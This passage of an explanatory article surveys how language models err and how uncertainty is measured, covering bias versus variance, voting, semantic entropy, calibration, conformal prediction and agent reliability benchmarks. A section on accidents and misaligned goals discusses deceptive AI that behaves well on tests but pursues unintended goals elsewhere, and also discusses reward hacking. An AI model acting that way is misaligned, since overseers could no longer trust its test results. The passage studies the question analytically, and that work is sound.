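To study the effect of size, the team grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On the easy groups, variance made up a smaller share of larger models' errors. On the hardest group, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Both bias and variance fell with size, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions. Google's larger Gemma 3 models were also slightly less consistent on the hardest group than its smaller ones, but Meta's Llama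 3 models did not follow this pattern.

Wrong answer keys could account for part of the result on easy questions. Hägele and colleagues assume that every key is correct. If a key is wrong, a good model gives the true answer every time, and its measured error is pure bias. Because larger models make fewer real mistakes, these false errors would make up a larger share of their measured errors.

The trend was clearer on the synthetic task, where bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. But these networks ran at temperature zero, so the variance must come from their different starting points, not from repeated attempts at the same problem. This variance is a different quantity from the one measured on GPQA, and the networks were tiny.

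The LessWrong user RobertM argues in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that the results on model size are mixed at best and that the abstract emphasises them selectively. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that two of the three settings in its summary figure show a robust positive relation between intelligence and error-incoherence. Those two settings are the synthetic task and a small survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence, and another group ranked them by how far they seemed to pursue a single goal. Neither setting measures repeated answers from a language model. The blog post fairly describes the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

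### Averaging and voting

Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the squared bias unchanged. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this by sampling 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaging up to 32 at a time. For a model that is right half the time, averaging 32 answers would reduce the squared error from 1 to about 0.52, and variance would make up 3% of the remaining error.

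A user usually wants one answer, not an average of probabilities, and so takes a vote among several attempts. Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most frequent one. If a model gives the correct date 40% of the time and the same wrong date 60% of the time, a majority vote over five attempts is correct only 32% of the time, because voting reduces the variance that produces the model's correct answers.

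On hard questions, taking a vote among a model's answers often lowers the chance of a correct answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, collected 64 answers from two small models to each question in GPQA Diamond. The vote was less likely to be right than a single answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Voting still raised average accuracy slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

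Voting can raise a model's average accuracy even when it lowers accuracy on most questions. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on each of six questions and 60% of the time on each of four others. If voting takes the first six to zero and the other four to 100%, average accuracy rises from 36% to 40%.

A developer can therefore repeat each failed case ten or twenty times to see whether the error is consistent. If the same wrong answer keeps coming back, more attempts won't help, and the developer has to change something else, such as the prompt, the available information or the model. Another method might override the majority answer, but *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) points out that this can also replace correct answers with wrong ones.

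Repetition is also useful for agents. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of AI agents on data-science tasks, 51.9% of the data-analysis failures that occurred in at least one run occurred in all three. Only 8.3% of tool and software-environment failures did, so trying again would often have been enough. But Hägele and colleagues warn that averaging is impractical when actions are irreversible, and they expect variance to build up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it.

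### Accidents and misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues count it as bias when a system competently pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, because it would fail consistently. A system with high variance would fail differently each time and cause something more like an industrial accident. Since variance dominated on long tasks, they infer that advanced AI will sometimes cause accidents but is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. The blog post imagines an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

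They still think goals matter, because a system trained on a badly chosen objective may pursue it very consistently. They therefore want relatively more research on such objectives and on reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the developer didn't intend.

A commenter on RobertM's post gives a better argument for the inference than the paper does. The commenter argues that a very capable system with the wrong goal should usually find the best way to reach it, and so fail the same way each time. Inconsistent failures are then some evidence against the idea that capability develops ahead of good goals, though the commenter calls them extremely weak evidence about much more capable AI.

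The evidence is weak mainly because most of the test questions have nothing to do with goals. A model that always picks the same wrong answer to a chemistry question probably has a misconception about chemistry, and hesitating between two answers doesn't show that a model lacks goals. RobertM makes a similar point about the synthetic task, where the small networks had a large bias because they lacked the ability to do better. The safety questions are more relevant, but they record how a model describes itself, which may differ from how it acts.

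A share of the error also doesn't indicate how much harm a system can do. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would have very high error-incoherence but could still be highly capable. Sohl-Dickstein thinks this would be a much better position to be in, because any unintended goal would differ from one run to the next. This would be true if the measurement covered the situations in which such goals matter.

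A deceptive system might behave well in tests and pursue its own goal elsewhere. Sohl-Dickstein says such a system would show up as bias, since it would consistently achieve an outcome nobody wanted. This follows from the definition of bias, but the bias would appear only in situations where the system stopped pretending. On a test it deliberately passed, its remaining errors could be ordinary inconsistent mistakes.

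Hägele and colleagues state some of these limits themselves. They need a well-defined target to measure bias, so they can't apply the method to hidden or open-ended goals. They also believe that none of their tasks had a meaningfully misspecified objective, so the experiments leave out the kind of consistent error they are most worried about. Sohl-Dickstein defends the work by arguing that trends in small systems have often extrapolated well to large ones, and says he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments. But the trend with size is inconsistent even within the paper, and its models are now several generations old.

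Some of the dispute was about the word "incoherence", which readers took to mean an inability to pursue a goal. In the comments, a member of the team agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications for AI safety. The blog post now specifies that the term means incoherence in errors.

### Why the split does not identify a source

Either kind of error can come from the data, from training or from the way the model is run, as the bridge example shows.

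| Source | The model always answers 1913 | The model sometimes answers 1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly all pages give 1913 | The pages disagree about the date |
| Training | Graders rewarded 1913 | Training left 1931 only slightly ahead of 1913 |
| Inference | A bug drops 1931 at temperature zero | Random sampling picks the less probable date |

An operator can turn variance into bias without changing the weights, by lowering the temperature. Suppose the model gives the correct year, 1931, a probability of 40% and 1913 a probability of 60%. At temperature one, the squared error is 1.2, and 40% of it is variance. At temperature zero, the model always answers 1913, so the error is 2 and all of it is bias.

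*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes failures to a lack of capability when an agent always fails a task, and to a lack of reliability when it sometimes fails. This is a reasonable first guess, but an agent will also fail every time if its scaffold lacks a necessary tool or the test rejects correct solutions.

*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analyses cases in which a model's most frequent answer to a question was wrong. It uses other runs to estimate how strongly the model preferred each wrong answer, then calculates how much agreement this preference alone would produce. For five open-weight models, the preference accounted for practically all of the agreement. For GPT-4.1, it accounted for 81% to 93% on GPQA Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME, but the GPT-4.1 data came from a different sampling procedure, so the models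 aren't directly comparable. The calculation shows that a model can have a stable preference for a particular wrong answer, but Zhang and colleagues say it can't determine whether that preference comes from training.

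## Whether a model's uncertainty reveals its wrong answers

Dividing a model's errors into consistent and inconsistent ones requires knowing the correct answers. Somebody who asks when the bridge opened doesn't know the answer, but can ask several times and see whether the model's answers agree. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a warning signal that most later work uses as a baseline.

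Farquhar and colleagues wanted to detect confabulations, their word for wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gives the right protein variant (KRAS G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), even though the instructions are identical. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes every time, such as those it makes because it learned a common misconception.

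### Grouping answers by meaning

The method samples ten answers to a question at temperature one. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if, given the question, each implies the other. The semantic entropy of the question x is

SE(x) = −Σᵢ P(Cᵢ | x) ln P(Cᵢ | x),

where P(Cᵢ | x) is the probability that the model gives an answer belonging to group Cᵢ. The main version estimates this from the token probabilities. A simpler version uses the share of sampled answers in each group, which works about as well and doesn't require access to the probabilities.

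Suppose the model answers "1931" four times, "It opened in 1931" three times, "The bridge opened in 1931" twice and "1913" once. Grouping by exact wording gives groups of 4, 3, 2 and 1, with an entropy of 1.28. Grouping by meaning gives groups of 9 and 1, with an entropy of 0.33. If the ten answers had named four different years in the proportions 4, 3, 2 and 1, both groupings would give 1.28. Only grouping by meaning distinguishes variation in phrasing from variation in facts. Its entropy ranges from zero, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to 2.30 (ln 10), when all ten differ in meaning.

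The grouping can go wrong. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method put the first answer in a separate group because the year doesn't imply the day. The resulting entropy wrongly suggested a confabulation.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google search questions and simple mathematics. For each question they also drew one answer at low temperature and checked whether it was correct. They measured how well confidence scores detected wrong answers by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the same measure as the AUC of the retinal models. In this test, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 if the scores are no better than chance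 and 1 if they rank every correct answer above every wrong one.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true, with examples | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping by meaning | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The wrong answers in this test included consistent mistakes, which the method isn't designed to catch, so Farquhar and colleagues regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. But users care about wrong answers of every kind, so 0.790 is the relevant figure for them.

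They also applied the method to 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written about 21 people. Generating a whole biography several times would mostly show that the model chooses different topics each time, so they had a model turn each claim into questions, sampled three new answers to each question, and computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true.

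### Calibration and discrimination

AUROC measures discrimination, which is how well confidence scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is a separate property, which is how closely stated confidence matches the observed share of correct answers. If a model gives ten answers, each with a confidence of 0.8, and eight are right, its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but the scores don't distinguish the two wrong answers from the others.

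The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups by confidence, and let wₖ be the share of answers in group k, fₖ their average confidence and aₖ their accuracy. Then

ECE = Σₖ wₖ |aₖ − fₖ|.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts, combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If all answers in a group have the same confidence, and a is the overall accuracy, it divides exactly into

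Brier = Σₖ wₖ(fₖ − aₖ)² − Σₖ wₖ(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first term measures miscalibration. The second, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between the groups, and higher resolution lowers the score. The last term, base-rate uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy. The table applies all three measures to different sets of scores for ten answers, eight of which are right.

| Confidence scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
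|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for all ten | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1.0 for five right answers, 0.6 for the other five | 0 | 0.81 | 0.12 |
| 0.6 for the right answers, 0.5 for the wrong ones | 0.42 | 1 | 0.178 |

The last set of scores has the worst calibration but separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A developer with some labelled answers could fix its calibration by converting 0.6 to 1 and 0.5 to 0. No conversion can make the first set separate right answers from wrong ones, because all its scores are equal. Kalai and colleagues propose penalties that make it worthwhile to abstain below a stated confidence. Under these penalties, a model with the first set of scores would answer either all ten questions or none.

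Semantic entropy isn't a probability, so it has no calibration error until somebody uses questions with known answers to convert it into a probability. An AUROC of 0.79 means that it separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but in about one in five pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher entropy.

### What later tests found

A detector's AUROC depends on how the tester decides which answers are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares a judge model with ROUGE, an old measure of how many words an answer shares with the reference answer. In a sample of 200 answers chosen to include many disagreements between the two, the judge model agreed with human annotators much better than ROUGE did.

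Replacing ROUGE with the judge model considerably lowered the scores of several detectors. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a model's output is according to that model's own probabilities, had the largest drop. Its AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584 for one model on Google search questions. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, calculated relative to the new score; relative to the old score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy was less affected than the other methods. Its average AUROC rose from 0.751 to 0.760 for a Llama model and fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for a Mistral model.

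The paper also finds that the mean and spread of answer length often detect wrong answers as well as semantic entropy does. Semantic entropy can still be useful, but it requires ten answers and many comparisons, so it should outperform a simple measure of length. Kossen and colleagues have tried to reduce this computation with semantic entropy probes. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the probes need less computation and detect wrong answers equally well.

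More seriously, answers can vary for reasons other than ignorance. For *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set has a single right answer, another accepts any of several answers ("Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and the third leaves out information needed to answer it, so only a request for clarification counts as correct.

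They tested 16 methods on five models, including GPT-4.1. They used the prediction–rejection ratio, which measures how much accuracy improves as a system rejects its least certain answers. The ratio is 0 if the system rejects answers at random and 1 if it rejects them in the best possible order.

| Method | Single-answer questions | Several valid answers | Single-answer and unclear questions | All three kinds |
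|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Confidence stated by the model | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Semantic density, a newer method that combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, performed best on single-answer questions but lost its lead when the test included other kinds of question. All 16 methods did worse on the mixed tests. Semantic entropy did almost as well as the best method when all three kinds were tested together, so the newer methods improve on it mainly on questions with one clear answer.

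### Uncertainty about the question and lack of knowledge

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the question or the data and remains no matter how much the model learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. Suppose a user asks when a town's bridge was built. If the town has two bridges, the uncertainty about which one the user means is aleatoric. If there is only one bridge and the model hasn't learned its date, the uncertainty is epistemic.

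The standard Bayesian formula, which Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) set out in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, considers many settings of the weights θ that are plausible given the training data:

H[y | x] = E_θ[H[y | x, θ]] + I[y; θ | x].

H is entropy. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty of the individual models, which counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the mutual information between the answer and the weights, which measures how much the models disagree and counts as epistemic uncertainty.

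Suppose two equally plausible models predict a year. If one gives 1931 a probability of 100% and the other gives 1913 a probability of 100%, their average prediction is 50% for each year and the total uncertainty is ln 2, or 0.69. All of it is epistemic, since neither model's own prediction has any uncertainty. If both models give each year 50%, the total is again 0.69, but all of it is aleatoric.

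Users of a chatbot have only one setting of the weights θ. Sampling more answers varies the tokens but not θ, so users can't estimate the second term that way. Training enough large models to estimate that term would be extremely expensive.

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, prove that the answer probabilities of one model can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Let p be the model's probabilities for K possible answers and p* the true ones. They define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy, which splits into

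−Σ p* log p = H(p*) + D(p*‖p).

The first term is aleatoric and the second, the KL divergence, is epistemic. For any p, the true distribution p* might equal p, which makes the epistemic part zero. Or only the model's least probable answer might be right. That answer has a probability of at most 1/K under p, so the epistemic part is then at least log K. No function of p can distinguish these cases.

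When a question has only one right answer, the epistemic part is −log of the probability the model gives that answer. High entropy then guarantees a high epistemic part, because no answer can have a high probability. This explains why semantic entropy works on trivia. But if a model is asked to name one part of the fire triangle and gives heat, fuel and oxygen a probability of about a third each, its entropy is high even though all three answers are right.

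Tomov and colleagues report that existing methods perform almost at random on questions with several valid answers. Goloburda and colleagues found a much smaller loss, but they measured whether each answer was acceptable. Tomov and colleagues measured how closely the model's probabilities matched estimates of the true ones, which come from how often facts occur together in text. When the question asks for a princess in the film *Frozen*, the estimates are 67% for Elsa and 33% for Anna. A model that always answers "Elsa" has an infinite KL divergence from these probabilities, although it is never wrong. The near-random result is therefore a problem for anyone who wants to measure a model's knowledge, but it may overstate the difficulty for someone who needs only one acceptable answer.

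Researchers also disagree about what the two terms mean. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a learner that has ruled out all but two models, one that predicts "yes" with certainty and one that predicts "no" with certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement between plausible models, but close to its minimum if it means the number of plausible models left. The paper also cites earlier work, including tests on image classifiers, in which estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, so the estimates were of little use for distinguishing one kind from the other.

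Conversation makes the boundary even less clear. The user's answer to a model's question, such as "Which bridge do you mean?", can remove uncertainty that looked irreducible. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, classes contradictions in training text as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, but a developer could also remove that uncertainty by correcting the pages about the bridge. The survey itself treats the two categories as insufficient for language models.

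Some recent work tries to measure ambiguity in other ways. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) estimates it from the possible clarifications of a question, without generating any answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses a separate ambiguity signal to adjust the uncertainty score before deciding which answers to reject.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, use people instead. They study labelling tasks with ordered categories and give the same instructions to two annotators who had no part in writing the answer key. If the annotators make a certain type of error at rate h and the model makes it at rate m, the part of the model's error due to the task is

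m · h/(h + m).

With h at 10%, this attributes 5 percentage points of error to the task for a model that errs 10% of the time, and 7.5 points for one that errs 30% of the time. The task is the same in both cases, so the estimate depends partly on the model. The human error rate is probably more useful, because it shows roughly how much disagreement to expect from careful people.

### Sets of answers with guaranteed coverage

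Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. It does this without dividing uncertainty into kinds.

A common version uses 99 questions with known answers and records, for each, one minus the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The 90th smallest of these 99 numbers is the threshold. If the threshold is 0.85, the set for a new question contains every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. For the bridge, where the model assigns 70% to 1931 and 20% to 1913, the set contains both years.

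In general, with n labelled questions and a permitted failure rate α, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest number, and the right answer y lies in the set C(x) with probability

P(y ∈ C(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The proof requires only that the old questions and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The number for the new question is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated.

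But the 90% is an average over questions. Suppose 80% of questions are about famous bridges and 20% are about bridges in small towns. Coverage of 97% for the first group and 62% for the second averages 90%, so the guarantee holds even though the sets miss the right answer to 38% of small-town questions. If small-town questions later rise to 60% of the total, overall coverage falls to 76%. The guarantee no longer applies because the new questions aren't exchangeable with the labelled ones. An operator can set a separate threshold for each group, but has to know the groups in advance and have labelled questions from each.

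Free-text answers cause a further difficulty because a system can list only the answers it has sampled. If the samples don't include the right answer for more than 10% of questions, no threshold on those samples can give 90% coverage. To reach 90%, the system would have to return "any answer at all" for some questions, which satisfies the guarantee but isn't useful.

### Confident wrong answers

If a model wrongly answers 1913 ten times out of ten, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten correct answers. This method therefore misses errors with low error-incoherence, which recur on every attempt.

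Suppose a model is asked each of 100 questions several times. It gives the same answer every time to 70 of them and is right on 63. Its answers to the other 30 vary, and it is right on 12. Rejecting the varying answers raises accuracy from 75% to 90% on the questions that remain. The seven wrong answers among the 70 are still there, and users may now trust them more because they passed a check.

*HACK* (2025) examines hallucinations that occur although the model has the relevant knowledge. Between 9% and 43% of them had high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. The range is wide partly because "high certainty" requires a cut-off, but confident errors appeared at other cut-offs too. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers with high probability and low semantic entropy. In both papers, many correct answers had low certainty, so a stricter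 cut-off would also reject more correct answers.

A model's false claims can look more certain as a long response continues. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) compared the first false claim in each run of consecutive false claims with the later ones in that run. Across four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, semantic entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims. There were 10,900 later claims and 2,858 first ones, so the signal was weaker for most of the false claims.

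A plausible reason is that the model treats its own earlier text as given. Once it has invented an architect for the bridge, it may produce the same invented biography for him every time. The finding comes from a single-author preprint on fairly small models. How much the effect harms detection also depends on whether the entropy of true claims falls at the same points in a response.

*Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* concludes that current methods mostly measure whether a model agrees with itself, and can't detect wrong answers that the model gives consistently. They do mostly measure agreement, but agreement is still informative. If it were unrelated to correctness, the AUROC would be about 0.5, not between 0.7 and 0.8. Tomov and colleagues prove that, for questions with one right answer, low entropy indicates knowledge with high probability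 if the model is accurate on average. A user who trusts ten identical answers is therefore relying on the model's general accuracy on such questions, which may be much lower for ones about small-town bridges than for ones about capital cities.

A model's internal state might reveal some errors that can't be detected from its answers. Liang and colleagues show a mathematics question for which the sampled answers agreed on a wrong result, but the internal state resembled states associated with uncertainty. This is only an illustration, from a model with half a billion parameters. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues tested also used the internal state, but it scored lower when the questions differed from its training examples.

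### Errors that different models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, so asking a second model may not catch a confident error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random.

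Models from the same company or with the same basic design were more likely to give the same wrong answers. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them.

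Some of this agreement may come from the test rather than the models, because certain wrong options are tempting to anyone. Wrong answer keys could also explain part of the trend with accuracy, since they make up a larger share of the measured errors of accurate models. They are less likely to explain why models from the same company resemble each other.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of four-option questions. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, they agree on 65.3% of questions, and 2% of these shared answers are wrong. Now suppose each model is still wrong on 20% of questions, but both are wrong on 10%, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. They then agree on 76% of questions, and about 8% of the shared answers are wrong. Checking for agreement still helps, since a single model's answer is wrong 20% of the time, but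 the error rate among shared answers is about four times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Shared errors also affect grading. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for judging others, the judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. The overrating was worse for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were mistaken. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against questions with known answers.

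### Checks from outside the model

An outside check helps when it brings in information that the model lacks or fails to use, such as the town's records for the bridge or the result of running a program. The knowledge graph that Alber and colleagues used can flag a false medical claim even if the model repeats it every time. But a retrieved web page that contains the same misprint as the training text will confirm the error.

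Chakrabarti's experiments include a check by a stronger model while a weaker model writes. Where the two models' token probabilities diverged strongly, the software steered the weaker model away from the tokens with the most unusual disagreement. This reduced the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the response, as checked against the web, by 35% to 74% across six models. This shows that a second model can prevent errors that the first model's own uncertainty misses. But anyone who can run the stronger model at every step could have it write the answer instead, and the stronger model may share the weaker one's mistakes.

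An operator can estimate how common confident errors are by checking a random sample of unanimous answers against reliable sources. If 15 of 300 sampled answers are wrong, an estimated 5% of all unanimous answers are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%. If none of the 300 is wrong, the rate is probably below 1%. The estimate holds only for the mix of questions the sample came from, so an operator who starts serving small towns has to check a new sample.

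## High accuracy with low repeatability

An agent that processes refunds correctly nine times out of ten is 90% accurate, but its owner still has to check every refund. Most published benchmark scores don't measure how often an agent succeeds again at the same task, because they average over single attempts. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind and at Princeton University ran the same tasks repeatedly, and in different versions, to measure this.

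Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p, independently on each attempt. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is called pass^k:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability 0.8, the chance of at least one success in four attempts (pass@4) is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 41%. A programmer who can test four versions of a program and keep one that works should look at pass@4, while someone who lets an agent issue four refunds unsupervised should look at pass^4.

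### Sixteen right answers to easy questions

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Each model answered every prompt six times, without web search or code.

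The main measure is family pass^4. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in total. If p₁ to p₄ are its chances of answering each prompt correctly, and attempts are independent, it passes with probability (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^4. The score is the average over all families. Family pass@4 is the share of families that the model solves at least once, and the "Family Reliability Gap" is the difference between family pass@4 and family pass^4.

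The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and all had a family pass@4 of 100%. Their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. The weakest of the 18 models had a family pass^4 of 18.6%. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points, but it adds little to these figures because family pass@4 was close to 100% even for the weakest model, which makes the gap nearly the same as 100% minus family pass^4.

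Any system with imperfect accuracy will score lower when it has to succeed 16 times, so a drop from 97% to 86% does not by itself show that the answers are erratic. If every answer had the same chance p of being right, independently of the others, family pass^4 would be p^16.

| | Single attempts correct | Family pass^4 if errors were independent | Family pass^4 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
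| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96–98% | 52–72% | 80.5% |
| Average of the top five | about 97% | about 61% | 85.8% |

The models got every answer in a family right much more often than independent errors would predict, so their wrong answers must cluster in a few families. Astra gets 2.2% of answers wrong, an average of 0.35 per family of 16. But only 7.6% of families contain any errors, so those families average about 4.6 wrong answers each. If errors were independent, families with at least one error would average 1.2.

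These figures could come from a model that is always right on 126 of the 136 families and right about 70% of the time on the other ten. The family score can't show whether the errors in those ten come from one difficult variation or from all four prompts. Either way, a developer would have only about ten families to investigate.

### How the prompts were chosen

Kelly and colleagues selected seed prompts that models sometimes got wrong, so the score doesn't estimate how reliably models answer everyday questions. In May and June 2026 they gave each candidate seed prompt four times to each of five models: two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. They kept the prompt only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. If each model has a 95% chance of answering a prompt correctly each time, there is a 64% chance that the prompt is kept. If each has a 99.9% chance, the chance of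 keeping the prompt falls to 2%. The exam therefore leaves out most of the questions that models almost never get wrong.

Reviewers also kept only prompts on which a failure would look absurd. The list of skills to test started from widely shared social-media posts about models' mistakes. These choices are sensible for collecting surprising weaknesses, but the same models would probably score much higher than 85.8% on a random sample of easy questions.

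The filter used older models than the ones that scored best, so the top scores aren't low simply because the same models had already failed the questions. The choice of filter models could still affect the ranking. Four of the five came from Google and Anthropic, so if new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam is harder for those companies' models than for OpenAI's.

Google DeepMind also makes some of the models it ranks. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 432 of the 544 prompts are private. This keeps other companies from training on them but also keeps outsiders from checking most of the questions and answers. The results don't suggest favoritism, since OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models had the highest single-attempt accuracy and Carbon, Google's flagship, had the lowest family score of the top five.

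People find the questions easy, but not trivial. At least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt correctly, and according to Faisal the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models were more accurate than the average rater. The raters' 90.8% can't be compared with a family pass^4 of 85.8%, which requires 16 right answers. If a person's errors were independent, an accuracy of 90.8% would give a family score of 21%, though people's errors probably cluster too.

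### Most of the errors are visual

Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. Visual errors were this common partly because 316 of the prompts (58%) include an image. But prompts with images also produced, on average, at least about twice as many errors each as text-only prompts.

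Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. A plausible explanation is that a model can't correct a misread picture by reasoning longer from the same misreading. The models had no tools during the exam, so a product that can zoom in on an image or run a counting program might do better.

### Twelve measures of an agent's behaviour

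Agents have tools, and they can fail in more ways than by giving a wrong answer. Rabanser and colleagues, the Princeton group, tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors.

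Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. The team then repeated the tasks under changed conditions. It had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each instruction, made tools fail with 20% probability, and altered details such as date formats and field names. Agents rated their own confidence after finishing, and a judge model checked for rule violations, such as changing a booking without authorization.

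Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the study, gives results for all 15 agents, averaged over the two benchmarks. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Category | Metric | How the team calculates it | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions between runs | 0.77–0.90 |
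| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions between runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation of costs divided by their mean | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | Accuracy with changed formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
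| Robustness | Paraphrase | Accuracy with paraphrases ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − expected calibration error | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC | 0.54–0.75 |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of violations | 0.39–0.88 |

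### What outcome consistency measures

Let p be the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The variance of the result is p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when an agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)².

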